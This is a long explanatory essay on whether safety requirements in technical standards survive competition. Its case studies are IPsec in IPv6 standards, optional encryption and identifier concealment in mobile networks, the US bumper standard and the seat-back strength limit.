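# Do safety requirements written into early technical standards survive later competitive pressure?

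## What a safety clause is and what it means for one to survive

A technical standard is a written specification for how to design, make or test something. Standards bodies, usually private organisations that work through committees of industry experts, write and revise them. Many standards contain safety clauses, which are individual requirements meant to prevent harm. A firm must meet the mandatory clauses, which use words like "shall", before it can claim to comply. It may skip recommended clauses, which use "should", if it has good reason. Coglianese (2022), in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, quotes a mandatory clause from an American fire code that bars open flames inside a crop maze.

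Committees often write safety clauses while a market is young and firms give up little by agreeing to them. As the market grows and rivals arrive, each requirement adds a cost to every unit sold. The wording of a clause often survives this pressure, but that is weak evidence that the protection survives too. A clause can stay unchanged in a standard for decades while manufacturers design around it or nobody checks whether they comply. Whether safety clauses survive is now a practical question for artificial intelligence, where standards bodies are writing some of their first.

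### Who writes the clauses and what makes them bind

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, accredits more than 230 standards bodies in the United States. It requires them to have an open process, a balance of interests, a consensus vote and a route of appeal. At ASTM International, one of the largest, a small task group drafts the standard, which must then pass votes in a subcommittee and a main committee. Anyone who votes against it must give a technical reason in writing, and the committee must either change the draft or find the objection unpersuasive. Coglianese, a law professor, warns that businesses dominate these bodies and may use them to their own advantage.

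A procedure like this slows every change, whether a firm wants to remove a safety clause or an engineer wants to fix an obsolete one. European standards take six years on average. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation meant to cut that to four, as EUbusiness reported in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal sets clearer deadlines for standards bodies and keeps "common specifications" as a fallback. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to it.

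A standard binds nobody on its own. The simplest way to make it binding is to write it into a contract. Coglianese describes an oil sale in which the parties agreed that an independent inspector would measure the cargo by named industry standards. The inspector did not follow them, and a federal court held that this invalidated the inspector's figures, even though the contract called those figures final. Government purchasing works the same way on a larger scale. The agency that manages US federal buildings has its own construction standards, and builders have to meet them to get the work.

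Courts also use standards to decide who is liable for an injury. The Nevada Supreme Court approved an instruction telling jurors to presume negligence if an elevator violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the injury. Conversely, Kentucky law presumes that a product is free of defects if it met the standards in place when it was designed and made. Under this rule, an old requirement that is no longer adequate for the hazard can still shield manufacturers who meet it.

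A safety clause can also become law through "incorporation by reference", in which a statute or regulation names a private standard and so gives its contents legal force. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS 2011) described this as a way for agencies to give legal effect to material that experts outside government have already written. Congress told the new workplace safety agency in 1970 to adopt national consensus standards unless doing so would not improve safety, and in 2008 it made ASTM's toy safety standards mandatory. The wording of the reference can determine whether later changes to a standard also change the law. Baltimore County's building code, for example, requires generators to meet the "latest editions" of two fire standards, so a committee that weakens or tightens those standards changes the county's law too. A law that named one fixed edition would keep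 the old clause in force even if the committee later weakened or tightened it.

The European Union has a more formal version, the harmonised standard, which the Commission requests from a recognised European body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it also meets the legal requirements the standard aims to cover. Use is voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another technical solution has to show compliance without the presumption, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a German guide for people who use standards at work, warns that citation in the Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. Adach (2026) notes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that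 even the legal status of harmonised standards is somewhat uncertain.

Checking whether a product meets a standard is a separate job from writing the standard. This checking is called conformity assessment, and it consists of testing, inspection or certification. Sometimes the manufacturer does it, sometimes an outside laboratory, and for certain products EU law calls for a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to certify. Manufacturers usually choose and pay their tester, which creates a problem of its own. Once goods are on sale, market surveillance authorities take over the checking, together with customs at the border. CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's summary of the EU's product rules, lists closer cooperation between the two among that year's changes. The committee that wrote the clause normally has no part in punishing violations, which is left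 to buyers who sue, agencies that fine the firm or pull the product, and courts that award damages.

### Four places where a clause can fail

A clause in a hypothetical standard for home batteries might read, "If one cell catches fire, the pack shall keep the fire from spreading to the next."

The text of a safety clause fails when the committee changes "shall" to "should", or permits the fire to spread after ten minutes. The committee can also push back the compliance date, the day from which new products must meet the requirement, which leaves households without the protection during the delay.

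A safety clause can stop covering the products it was meant for even if its text never changes. Suppose a standard covers battery packs above one kilowatt-hour, and a manufacturer brings out a 0.9 kilowatt-hour module that clips to others like it. A customer could then mount ten of them on a garage wall, nine kilowatt-hours in total, and none of the modules would fall under the standard.

The test may also be the problem if it doesn't cover the conditions of use. A new battery pack can pass when the laboratory heats one cell at room temperature, and a pack of the same design can still catch fire eight years later in a hot garage.

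Finally, a safety clause can fail because it isn't enforced. Its text, scope and test may all be sound, but nobody checks whether the packs on sale match the one the laboratory approved. Someone who reads only successive editions of the standard will notice changes in the text and perhaps gaps in the scope. Failures of testing and enforcement show up only in products, test reports and inspection records, which are much harder to get.

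Over time, then, a clause can end up in one of five states:

- Kept: the text stands, and current products still have to do something to meet it.
- Strengthened: a revision requires more, or covers more products.
- Lowered: a revision, repeal or delay weakens the text.
- Avoided: the text stands and products escape it, through a gap in the scope, a test that misses the hazard, or breaches that nobody punishes.
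- Outgrown: the text stands but no longer demands anything of current products.

An outgrown clause may be harmless if the industry has become much safer than its old standard requires, but it is a problem if the hazard has changed, as it would if new batteries released toxic gas instead of spreading fire. Some firms can also avoid a clause in the same years that others follow it.

*Litigating Policy Drift*, a study of ageing rules in court, identifies two forms of rigidity that make a rule outdated: "interval freezing", where a number stays fixed as conditions change, and "categorical freezing", where a set of categories does. The same distinction can be applied to standards, where a frozen number tends to produce an outgrown clause and a frozen category tends to produce an avoided one, because firms invent products that fall outside the category.

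### Why competition might wear safety down

Buyers cannot see whether a battery has a fire barrier, so a firm that fits one cannot charge more for it. The firm bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads to neighbours, insurers and even competitors, who gain when the public trusts the industry. Each firm therefore does better by skipping the barrier whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone fitted one. These firms will press standards bodies and governments for relief from the requirement, and a government that wants their factories has a reason to give way.

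This is usually called a race to the bottom. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) traces the idea to American company law. A company could obtain its charter in any state and do business in all of them, so states competed for chartering fees by relaxing their rules, and Delaware won with the rules that managers liked best.

The argument is a good one, but the evidence for it across countries is surprisingly thin. Vogel and Kagan review a large literature and find that strict environmental rules have had little effect on where firms put their plants, partly because compliance costs less than people suppose. They also cite the economist David Wheeler, who found that air quality improved in major cities in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States during decades of freer trade. Wheeler's result is more telling here because air quality reflects lax enforcement as well as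 lax rules. The air may still be dirtier than it would have been if governments had not feared for their competitiveness, a weaker form of the worry that Vogel and Kagan call a political drag.

Protection can erode in a second way, without a race. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that most American social programmes had resisted formal cuts while the cover they gave against risk became less complete. Hacker calls this policy drift, which Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, define as a substantial change in a policy's effects, without any change in its formal rules, because the circumstances around it have changed. The standard example is a minimum wage with no link to inflation, which buys less every year even though the law stays the same.

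Drift suits opponents of regulation because blocking an update is easier than passing a repeal and harder to trace. Galvin and Hacker add that drift needs no opponent, since an overworked legislature can let a rule become outdated while it attends to other things. They mention automatic updating as a remedy, such as a wage that rises with prices. Their work is about legislatures, but consensus committees seem at least as prone to drift, because a few determined objectors can hold up a revision while the old text stays in force.

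### Why strict rules might hold or spread

The opposing expectation is that firms that already comply have good commercial reasons to defend the clause. They have redesigned the product, retooled the factory and paid for the certificate, and relaxing the clause would give an advantage to a cheaper rival that had done none of this.

David Vogel's "trading up" extends the point to international trade. When a large, rich market sets a strict product rule, exporters have to meet it or lose the market. Those that comply would rather make one version than two, so they ask their own government to adopt the same rule, which also burdens local competitors who never exported. Vogel named this the California effect, the opposite of the Delaware effect. Campaigners and regulated firms end up on the same side, a coalition known in the literature as "Baptists and bootleggers" because both groups favoured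 laws against the sale of alcohol. A similar overlap of interests appears in BEUC's *Towards the EU Product Act*, where the European consumer organisation complains that non-compliant imports endanger consumers and expose compliant European businesses to unfair competition.

Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the effect likely:

1. The rule concerns the product itself and not the way firms make it.
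2. The strict market is large relative to the lax one.
3. Changing the rule costs little compared with keeping access to the market.
4. The country's main export market is significantly stricter than the country itself.

The third condition explains some failures. When the EU banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its own rules because switching would have been expensive, and it lost the market. As for successes, *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence consistent with trading up in car emission standards, based on exports from developing countries to countries with stricter limits.

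The first condition is awkward for safety because many safety clauses cover process, such as how a firm tests, documents or supervises its work. An importing country can refuse a car with a dirty exhaust, but it cannot tell from a steel beam how much sulphur the furnace released. Vogel and Kagan report that EU rules on production methods often settled near the lowest common denominator, while EU product rules moved towards those of the strictest members. Importing countries can still influence process, though. Greenhill and colleagues found that labour rights in exporting countries depended on the labour rights of the countries they sold to and not on how much they traded overall.

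### When ignoring a clause pays

Both expectations depend on an assumption about whether a firm that skimps on safety escapes the consequences. The battery example, whose numbers are all invented, shows how much that assumption matters.

Suppose meeting a fire clause costs a firm $40 a unit. The firm sells a million units, so ignoring the clause saves $40 million, but the penalty if the authorities catch it is $300 million. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 0.05 × $300 million, or $15 million, so ignoring the clause is profitable. With a 20% chance, the expected penalty is $60 million, and complying is cheaper. The break-even chance is 40/300, or about 13%. A government that cuts its inspection budget could push the chance below that level, making it profitable to ignore the clause even though its wording hasn't changed.

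A large penalty also works only if the firm can pay it. Suppose a newcomer with the same sales has only $50 million in assets. It cannot lose more than that, so a 20% chance of the $300 million penalty costs it $10 million on average, and ignoring the clause is profitable again. Established firms are therefore right to worry about such rivals.

Now suppose that electricity companies refuse to connect any battery without a valid certificate. The firm earns $100 on each battery that meets the clause and $140 on each one that does not, provided that a customer can use it. If the companies check every connection, the firm earns $100 million by complying and nothing by not complying. If they check only some, complying is still the better choice once they turn away more than about 29% of the non-compliant batteries (40/140), or fewer if the firm has already paid to build them. Refusal also works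 on the newcomer with no assets, because it stops the money coming in instead of trying to recover it later. But the companies check only for a certificate, so refusal is only as good as the test behind the certificate.

Many firms comply for reasons that this calculation leaves out, such as their reputation or an engineer who will not sign off a noncompliant design. The calculation applies to firms without such reasons, and those firms set the price in a price war.

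### Which clauses get studied

The known cases are not a random sample. When a fire kills people, an inquiry follows, and investigators read the standard line by line. A famous success gets a name, such as the "California effect". A clause that works for forty years draws no attention, and neither does one that lapsed without causing an accident anyone noticed.

Scholars often deliberately choose cases in which drift has already occurred. Galvin and Hacker wanted to know what happens after drift sets in, so they picked four policies, on labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, that had all drifted. This design suits their question, but it cannot show how common drift is.

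The distortion can be large. If 50 of 1,000 safety clauses failed badly, and researchers wrote up all 50 failures along with 50 of the 950 that held, a reader of that literature would conclude that half of all safety clauses fail, when the true figure is 5%. The real number of standards is much larger than in this example. By Coglianese's count, the International Organization for Standardization alone has more than 23,000, while there are at most a few dozen well-documented case histories. Such histories are good evidence of how a clause fails and of what was in place where one held, but poor evidence of how often clauses fail or hold.

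## Security requirements in telecom standards that were optional or unenforced

Phones and internet equipment have to exchange data with products from other makers, so their standards specify in great detail what every device must be able to do. They often contain much less about which features the equipment's owner must leave switched on. As a result, manufacturers often have to build in encryption, but network operators can decide whether to use it. A manufacturer can truthfully claim compliance even if the operator encrypts no traffic.

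Even a mandatory security feature can be left out if nobody checks for it. The best documented case is IPsec, an encryption system that every IPv6 device once had to include.

### IPsec in IPv6

IPv6 is the current version of the protocol that gives devices their internet addresses and carries packets of data between them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body for internet protocols, designed it in the 1990s to replace IPv4, which was running out of addresses. IPsec is a companion set of protocols that can encrypt each packet and detect tampering. It works underneath applications, so it can protect email, web pages and file transfers without changing the programs.

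RFC 4294, the IETF's 2006 list of requirements for IPv6 devices, made support for IPsec mandatory. Devices only had to include IPsec, so a laptop that never turned it on still met the requirement.

The requirement was also of little use at scale, because vendors could leave out automatic key negotiation. Two devices can use IPsec only if they share secret keys. RFC 4294 made it mandatory to let an administrator enter keys by hand, but it only recommended software that negotiates them automatically, such as the Internet Key Exchange protocol (IKE). Entering keys by hand works for a few machines, but an office of 100 devices with a separate key for each pair would need 4,950 keys. RFC 4294 was also inconsistent, because it mandated an IPsec specification that effectively required the newer version of IKE.

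In *IPv6 Node Requirements* (RFC 6434), Jankiewicz, Loughney and Narten (2011) changed IPsec support from mandatory (MUST) to recommended (SHOULD). They gave two main reasons. Some devices, such as sensors, have hardware too limited to justify the full IPsec design, and a single-purpose device may need only the security built into its one application. Other security methods had also spread, above all Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web traffic, and SSH, which protects remote logins. They wrote that no single approach had proved ideal for every need and that IPsec was unlikely to displace the others. They added that security in practice depends on key distribution, certificates and operating procedures as much as on the protocol.

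The same document is still strict about a routing feature that the IETF had withdrawn over security concerns, which devices MUST treat as unrecognised. Vendors can comply with almost no work because the device only has to ignore the feature, whereas IPsec required them to add code, memory and a key system.

The weaker wording has lasted. *IPv6 Node Requirements* (Chown, 2019), published as RFC 8504, keeps the SHOULD from the 2011 version and repeats the reasons for it almost word for word. The IETF published RFC 8504 as a Best Current Practice, a higher status than the 2011 version, which was only informational. The July 2026 draft of the next revision (Chown, Loughney and Winters, 2026) still has SHOULD.

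### What the engineers argued about

The IETF working group debated the change on its public mailing list from at least 2008. In February of that year, Kevin Kargel objected to "mandatory cost factors for end devices" and suggested a MUST for routers and a SHOULD for everything else, so that low-risk devices could stay cheap.

A participant who signed as Tony argued for keeping the MUST for IPsec. Tony said the mandate was meant to escape from "47 flavors of security" that nobody configured correctly. Two devices with no prior contact need at least one security protocol in common, which is assured only if every vendor has to build the same one. Tony predicted that vendors would never implement IPsec if the requirement became a SHOULD. Tony also conceded that an operator of a closed network could tell its suppliers to leave IPsec out, so even the rule's defenders saw it as a guarantee that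 unfamiliar devices would share a protocol, not as a duty to encrypt.

Another proposal, made by Julien Laganier in 2010, would have kept the MUST and required both IPsec and IKE "except for constrained devices" that could not run them. Bob Hinden answered that SHOULD already meant this, since the IETF's definition lets an implementer depart from it for a valid reason after weighing the consequences. Thomas Narten, one of the three editors of the 2011 text, thought the exemption would only shift the argument to which devices count as constrained. Narten wrote that a device could often run IPsec, but only by giving up a feature its maker valued more or by adding memory and cost.

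A maker of laptops without IPsec would break the rule under Laganier's version but could offer a reason for leaving it out under Hinden's. The difference matters only if somebody asks for the reason, and nobody in the debate was responsible for asking. By August 2010, Narten had reported support for SHOULD after presenting the question at two meetings in Maastricht.

A few weeks after RFC 6434 appeared, the question of whether to require IPsec came up again among European network operators, who were revising a guide for buying IPv6 equipment. Fernando Gont, a security researcher, remarked that the old MUST had been mostly "words on paper". Kaeo (2011), in *RIPE-501 replacement document*, agreed that many IPv6 devices had lacked IPsec for many years, and recalled a 2008 comment that the choice between MUST and SHOULD would make little difference to what vendors built.

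If that is right, practice changed before the standard did, which reverses the usual order. Vendors had been avoiding the IPsec requirement for years before the IETF weakened it in 2011, and the new wording mostly described what they were already doing. Tony's prediction also looks wrong. In 2015 Mel Beckman, a network engineer, wrote on an operators' mailing list that the vast majority of IPv6 devices on the internet had IPsec and that performance was no longer a problem. This is one engineer's impression, not a count, and it doesn't show how many devices used IPsec. Still, nobody seems to have seen vendors abandon it after the IETF dropped the MUST. Demand is the more likely reason for adoption. A participant in the 2010 debate who signed as Raj observed that ordinary devices used IPsec mainly to connect to company networks from outside, which employers pay for.

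The word MUST did have force in purchasing. Pekka Savola had argued on the list that the requirements document was only informational, so even a MUST in it meant "basically nothing". Narten replied that people treated it as binding anyway. The US Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had both relied heavily on RFC 4294 when they wrote purchasing profiles, which would be mandatory for products sold to the government. The plan for the European buyers' guide was also to keep requiring IPsec in everything except low-power devices, even after the IETF had stopped requiring it.

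### Weak and missing ciphers in mobile networks

Digital mobile standards have had an unencrypted option from the start. GSM, the second-generation system that European operators began to launch in 1991, encrypted the radio link between phone and mast with a family of ciphers called A5. The main cipher was A5/1. A5/2 was a deliberately weaker version for export, because Western governments then restricted sales of strong cryptography abroad. A third setting, A5/0, left the link unencrypted.

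Cryptographers showed publicly in 1999 how weak the A5/2 cipher was, but 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes mobile specifications, didn't prohibit makers from putting it in new phones until 2007. The same rule kept A5/1 mandatory, although researchers had broken that too, and required every phone to support the unencrypted mode. A phone that refused to work without encryption would have been useless on networks that didn't encrypt, and travellers would have noticed that much sooner than a loss of privacy.

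Later generations kept the unencrypted option, which engineers call the "null" scheme. 5G equipment must support both encryption and integrity protection, which detects tampering, but operators choose whether to use them, according to *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024). The exception is integrity protection for control signals, the messages that set up and manage a connection. For these, the standard forbids the null scheme except in cases such as emergency calls. 4G has no integrity protection for the user's own data on the radio link, so 5G did raise the requirement, but only for what equipment must support, not for what operators must use.

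3GPP released its first 5G security specification in March 2018. *Security and Protocol Exploit Analysis of the 5G Specifications* (Piqueras Jover and Marojevic, 2018) pointed out that the specification still allowed null encryption and null authentication. It also warned that a phone implicitly trusts whichever network serves it, and that this network might not enforce the optional security features.

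5G's main new privacy feature is likewise mandatory for compliant equipment to support but optional for operators to use. Every subscription has a permanent number, and 4G phones sometimes send it over the air unencrypted, which makes it possible to track their owners. 5G phones can encrypt the number into a Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI), which only the home operator can decrypt. *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)*, a NIST paper by Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues (2026), explains that operators may leave the feature off and urges them to turn it on.

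The subscriber's number is hidden only if the operator's equipment supports SUCI, the operator enables it, the SIM card carries the necessary information, and the protection scheme is not set to null. When Bartock and colleagues tried the combinations on a test network, the number was readable in the phone's first message both with SUCI disabled and with SUCI enabled under the null scheme. An operator could therefore truthfully report that it had enabled SUCI while leaving its subscribers' numbers exposed.

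### How many operators switch protections on

Studies of live networks are fairly small, partly because researchers usually have to be within range of the mast. For 4G, *Beyond PS-LTE* (2020), a study of networks for the emergency services, cites a test of 12 networks in five European countries that found four misconfigured. With so small a sample, the true share could easily be far from a third.

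Wi-Fi calling allows a much larger sample because phones connect to their operators over the public internet, so researchers can test operators worldwide from one place. The connection uses IPsec, which operators need in this setting. The mobile specification recommends strong encryption for it but leaves the choice to configuration. Gegenhuber, Frenzel and Weippl (2024), in *Never Gonna Give You Up*, contacted the servers of 445 operators and offered to connect without encryption. On the signalling layer, which sets up the connection, 17 servers (about 4%) accepted, and on the tunnel that carries the traffic, at least 43 (about 10%) did. The real number for the tunnel is probably higher because some servers ignored requests that did not come from a subscriber.

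Gegenhuber and colleagues also examined the settings for 270 operators stored in a recent Xiaomi phone. Eighteen of those profiles allowed an unencrypted tunnel, and four of the 18, all North American, also allowed an unencrypted signalling layer. Most calls on those networks may well be encrypted, but a fault or an attacker can cause an unencrypted connection where the settings permit one. Gegenhuber and colleagues add that operators can fix the server side easily, while changes to phones already in use are slow and cumbersome.

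The 5G standard kept its new protections, but they didn't apply to what most people first bought as 5G. Most operators launched "non-standalone" 5G, which adds 5G radio to an existing 4G core network and keeps 4G's handling of identities. By the end of 2021, only 22 of more than 176 commercial 5G networks were standalone, according to *European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recorded signals from two operators in six Spanish cities. The encryption and integrity settings on the phone's connection always seemed to comply with the standard, but standalone networks were generally absent, so customers with a 5G phone and a 5G signal were still exposed to weaknesses inherited from 4G.

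Results since then are better but uneven. Lasierra, Ludant and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking 5G Security*, extended the measurements to cities in Spain, Germany, France, Canada and elsewhere, and found near-complete compliance in the North American networks and lower compliance in Europe. Drawing on earlier results, they also placed China below North America. The newest audit, *5G-Shark* by Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues (2026), covered commercial standalone networks. The operators concealed the subscriber's permanent number in every case but one, which involved an old SIM card. Earlier studies had often found concealment missing, so this is progress, though the main tests covered only two operators. The remaining weakness the audit found on the network side was in the temporary identifiers that stand in for the permanent number, which some operators change too predictably.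 The standard again makes the stronger methods for generating these identifiers optional.

### Was competition the cause?

Competition played some part. Kargel's complaint about mandatory costs and Narten's point about memory both concern products that have to sell against cheaper or better-equipped ones. The evidence for mobile networks is less direct. *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues, 2024) noted that most 5G networks still relied on 4G cores. Firms may have chosen this to offer 5G sooner, but cost or compatibility could also explain it. Lasierra and colleagues (2023) blamed both the optional clauses and the limits that cost, compatibility and performance placed on operators.

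In a race to the bottom, firms would comply while the market was young, and compliance would fall as rivals arrived. IPsec doesn't fit this pattern, because many vendors never complied. Nor does 5G, where concealment of the subscriber's number seems to have become more common as the market matured. If competition were the main force, near-complete compliance in North America and less in Europe would also be odd, since operators compete for customers in both. Official advice may have helped in the United States, where an advisory council to the Federal Communications Commission recommended in 2021 that operators use SUCI without the null scheme, except for emergency calls from devices unknown to the operator. But that advice can't account for Canada, and nobody appears to have tested whether it made a difference in the United States.

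Other causes explain more than competitive pressure does. Export control accounts for A5/2, which was designed to be weak before there was much competition in digital mobile calls. Backward compatibility accounts for the unencrypted mode in every GSM phone and for much of the delay in 5G. For IPsec, the best explanation is that TLS protected traffic instead. TLS needs no cooperation from the network and no keys shared in advance, and it improved after 2011 as browser makers forced websites onto newer versions. An internet user whose traffic goes through TLS has lost little from IPsec being only a SHOULD. No such substitute hides a subscriber's number from someone listening to the radio link, so the optional clauses in mobile standards are more worrying.

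The delay that security adds is harder to judge because it is easy to exaggerate. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) reports 20,000 measurements of the delay between a phone and the operator's core network. Integrity protection, which detects tampering, was not measurably faster alone than with encryption, so an operator that already uses it gains no measurable speed by leaving encryption off. The comparison doesn't show whether turning on integrity protection in the first place adds much delay.

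Even without a price war, an operator wins no customers by hiding subscribers' permanent numbers, because subscribers can't see that protection any more than battery buyers can see the fire barrier. Lasierra and colleagues proposed in 2026 that phones warn their owners when a network asks for an unencrypted identity, which would at least let customers see the difference.

### A mandatory word without a test

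There is little sign that products changed after the IETF relaxed its IPsec requirement for IPv6 nodes from MUST to SHOULD in 2011. Vendors had not been building IPsec because of the MUST, so relaxing it gave them no reason to stop. The IETF publishes specifications but doesn't certify devices or punish vendors that fall short. Buyers can do both, and vendors without IPsec could lose sales where buyers' guides required it.

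A second difficulty in mobile networks is that a phone or base station can pass a laboratory test for supporting encryption even if the operator leaves it off. Checking whether encryption is used requires a test on the live network, which is inexpensive for anything sent by radio. The 2023 Spanish study needed a handheld analyser, two SIM cards and about 15 minutes at each location, and Gegenhuber and colleagues worked remotely. A regulator could run similar tests every month and publish the results by operator.

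Operators can use IPsec to protect the links between parts of their own 5G networks, but *5G System Security Analysis* (2021) describes the extent of its use as unclear. An outsider could find out only by auditing the operator or breaking into its network. Enforcing a requirement to protect these links would therefore take an auditor with the right to inspect the network, which a standards body can't grant. In the United States, a 2025 ruling that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks was rescinded the same year.

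## Numerical limits in car standards that were lowered or left to go out of date

American car safety rules avoid the main weaknesses of the telecom clauses. They are federal law, many of them set a number that a laboratory can check, and a carmaker cannot install a part such as a bumper and leave it switched off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the rules as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and can order a recall when a car does not meet them.

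A numerical limit can still become less effective if regulators lower it, or if they leave it unchanged while cars change and engineers learn more about crashes. NHTSA halved the test speeds in its bumper standard in 1982. The federal minimum for seat-back strength has not changed since 1967, when ordinary seats already exceeded it.

### Bumpers, from 5 mph to 2.5

NHTSA issued its first bumper rule in April 1971, for passenger cars of the 1973 model year. In the test a car hits a barrier at low speed, and certain parts must come through undamaged. La Heist and Ephraim (1987), in *An Evaluation of the Bumper Standard*, set out the stages that followed:

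| Model years | Test speed | Damage the rule did not allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 5 mph front, 2.5 mph rear | Safety-related parts, such as headlamps and the fuel system |
| 1974–78 | 5 mph front and rear, 3 mph at the corners | Safety-related parts |
| 1979 | As above | Also any outer surface except the bumper |
| 1980–82 | As above | Also dents in the bumper deeper than 3/8 inch, or a shift of more than 3/4 inch |
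| 1983 onwards | 2.5 mph front and rear, 1.5 mph at the corners | Safety-related parts and outer surfaces except the bumper |

A month after the first version of the bumper rule took effect, Congress changed its purpose. The Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act of 1972 required the agency to write bumper standards that would cut costs to the public as far as feasible, weighing the price of the bumper against repair bills, insurance and owners' time, as well as health and safety. The bumper standard is therefore only partly a safety requirement. A strong bumper can prevent hazards such as a smashed headlamp or a leaking fuel tank, but at 5 mph it mostly prevents damage to bodywork. The argument about bumpers was mainly about money, unlike the fight over airbags in the same years.

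The first attempt to lower the 5 mph bumper standard failed. The average set of bumpers had grown from 79 pounds on 1972 cars to 150 pounds on 1974 cars, and fuel was short. In January 1975 NHTSA proposed cutting the standard to 2.5 mph, then raising it to 4 mph for 1979 models. Two studies it had sponsored suggested that many bumpers no longer paid for themselves. After public hearings and written comments brought in new data, the agency decided in March 1975 to keep 5 mph, as it explained in a letter to Senator Birch Bayh. In the letter, it also answered a member of the public who thought a safety agency should not concern itself with dents, noting that the 1972 Act did not limit the standard to safety damage.

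The evidence was much better by April 1981, when the NHTSA study *Evaluation of the Bumper Standard* (LaHeist and Ichter, 1981) compared cars built before and after the rule. It used 65,000 insurance claims, a survey of 10,223 households and the parts of 94 dismantled bumper systems. Cars built to the standard were damaged in low-speed collisions 20 to 30% less often. But the standard had added more weight and cost to cars than any other safety standard. Front bumpers had tended to repay their cost, but rear bumpers never had.

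A new administration was reviewing all of the agency's rules that year and took up this finding. In May 1982 the agency halved the test speeds and dropped the limit on dents. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so a bumper tested at 2.5 mph needs to absorb only a quarter of the energy of one tested at 5 mph.

The 1981 study did not fit well with the agency's decision to relax both the front and rear bumper standards. If only the rear bumpers cost more than they saved, the obvious step was to relax the rear standard alone. But the study compared 5 mph bumpers with unregulated ones, so it could not show whether a 2.5 mph front bumper would be even better value than a 5 mph one.

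Consumer advocates expected carmakers to keep the savings from the weaker bumper standard instead of lowering prices, and to earn more from selling replacement parts. Insurers predicted that collision premiums would rise by 15 to 20%. They had a film in which a car with the stronger bumper came through a 5 mph crash unmarked, while the same model with a weaker one needed nearly $500 of repairs. State Farm, Allstate and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sued the agency. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (1985), upheld the cut in an opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia. According to a judge who wrote separately in *Center for Auto Safety v. Peck*, the court held that the agency had not acted arbitrarily in finding that the weaker standard satisfied the safety law and was the most cost-effective choice. The court was reviewing the agency's reasoning, so its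 ruling does not establish that the new limit was the best one.

### What carmakers did with the lower limit

La Heist and Ephraim set out to measure the effect of the cut. Many carmakers had left their bumpers alone, so those cars could serve as a control group for other things that might have changed between 1982 and 1983, such as repair prices. Contractors took apart the bumpers of about 60 models from each model year from 1981 to 1984. The researchers then classed the newer cars as "changed" if their bumpers had weaker parts than their predecessors' and "unchanged" if the bumpers were essentially identical. Damage data came from a national survey of drivers, which included bumps that nobody had reported to an insurer, and from State Farm's claim files, excluding crashes that caused injuries or needed a tow truck.

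Only 35% of the cars sold in 1983 and just over half of those sold in 1984 had weaker bumpers, whereas the critics' worst estimates had assumed that every company would go straight down to the new minimum. Carmakers weakened the bumpers of small cars more often than those of large ones. The bumpers changed in 1983 weighed 72 pounds a set, down from 85, and cost $114, down from $138. In 1984 the cost rose to $125, partly because carmakers had added energy-absorbing material to some designs.

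The weaker bumpers let more damage through. Among cars with them, the share of insurance claims involving the bumper rose from 59% to 65%, mostly because of damage to the rear. But the average claim cost $62 less to repair, out of roughly $1,000. In the unreported collisions, the researchers found no significant difference in how often cars were damaged or in repair costs.

Over a car's ten-year life, owners of cars with weaker bumpers paid an estimated $44 less for the bumpers and $36 more for repairs. The net saving of $8 is not statistically significant. In 1982 the agency had predicted that owners would save $91 on bumpers and pay $76 more for repairs, a net saving of $15. Lamps, radiators and fuel tanks suffered no more damage than before. Hood latches suffered more, but a failed latch rarely causes a crash.

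This is a good study, but it has limits. The researchers judged a bumper's strength by inspecting its parts rather than crashing it. Carmakers chose which models to change, and they may have chosen the ones where it mattered least. The $44 is an estimate based on dismantled parts, not an observed drop in showroom prices, so it can't show whether critics were right that carmakers would pocket the difference.

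Even so, two years after the limit was lowered, almost half the market still had bumpers designed for the old rule. This is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, which should have brought every model to the new limit quickly, since buyers notice the lower price and fuel bill that come with a cheaper, lighter bumper. Redesigning a bumper also costs money, and some companies may have thought that their customers liked the strong ones.

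### A seat-back limit that seats already exceeded

In a rear-end crash, the struck car jumps forward and its occupants press back into their seats. If a seat back gives way, the occupant can slide up and out from under the seat belt (engineers call this ramping) and hit the rear seat or a child sitting there.

FMVSS 207, the federal seating standard, requires seat backs to withstand a torque, or turning force, of at least 373 newton-metres. This torque is the rearward pull at the top of the seat frame multiplied by the height of that point above the occupant's hip. If the top of the frame is 0.535 metres above the hip, the pull is about 700 newtons, roughly the weight of a 70-kilogram adult. The test applies the load slowly to an empty seat.

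NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Seating Systems* (2024) traces the number to a voluntary recommended practice that the engineering society SAE published in 1963. SAE asked for 480 newton-metres, measured around the point where the seat frame bolts to its adjusters. The federal rule of February 1967 changed this to 373 newton-metres, measured around the hip, without giving a reason. The change may not have lowered the requirement, because the hip is higher than the bolts and the same pull produces a larger torque around a lower point. On the seat dimensions above, the two figures demand the same force if the bolts sit about 15 centimetres below the hip. In 1968 SAE changed its figure to match the government's, and neither has changed since.

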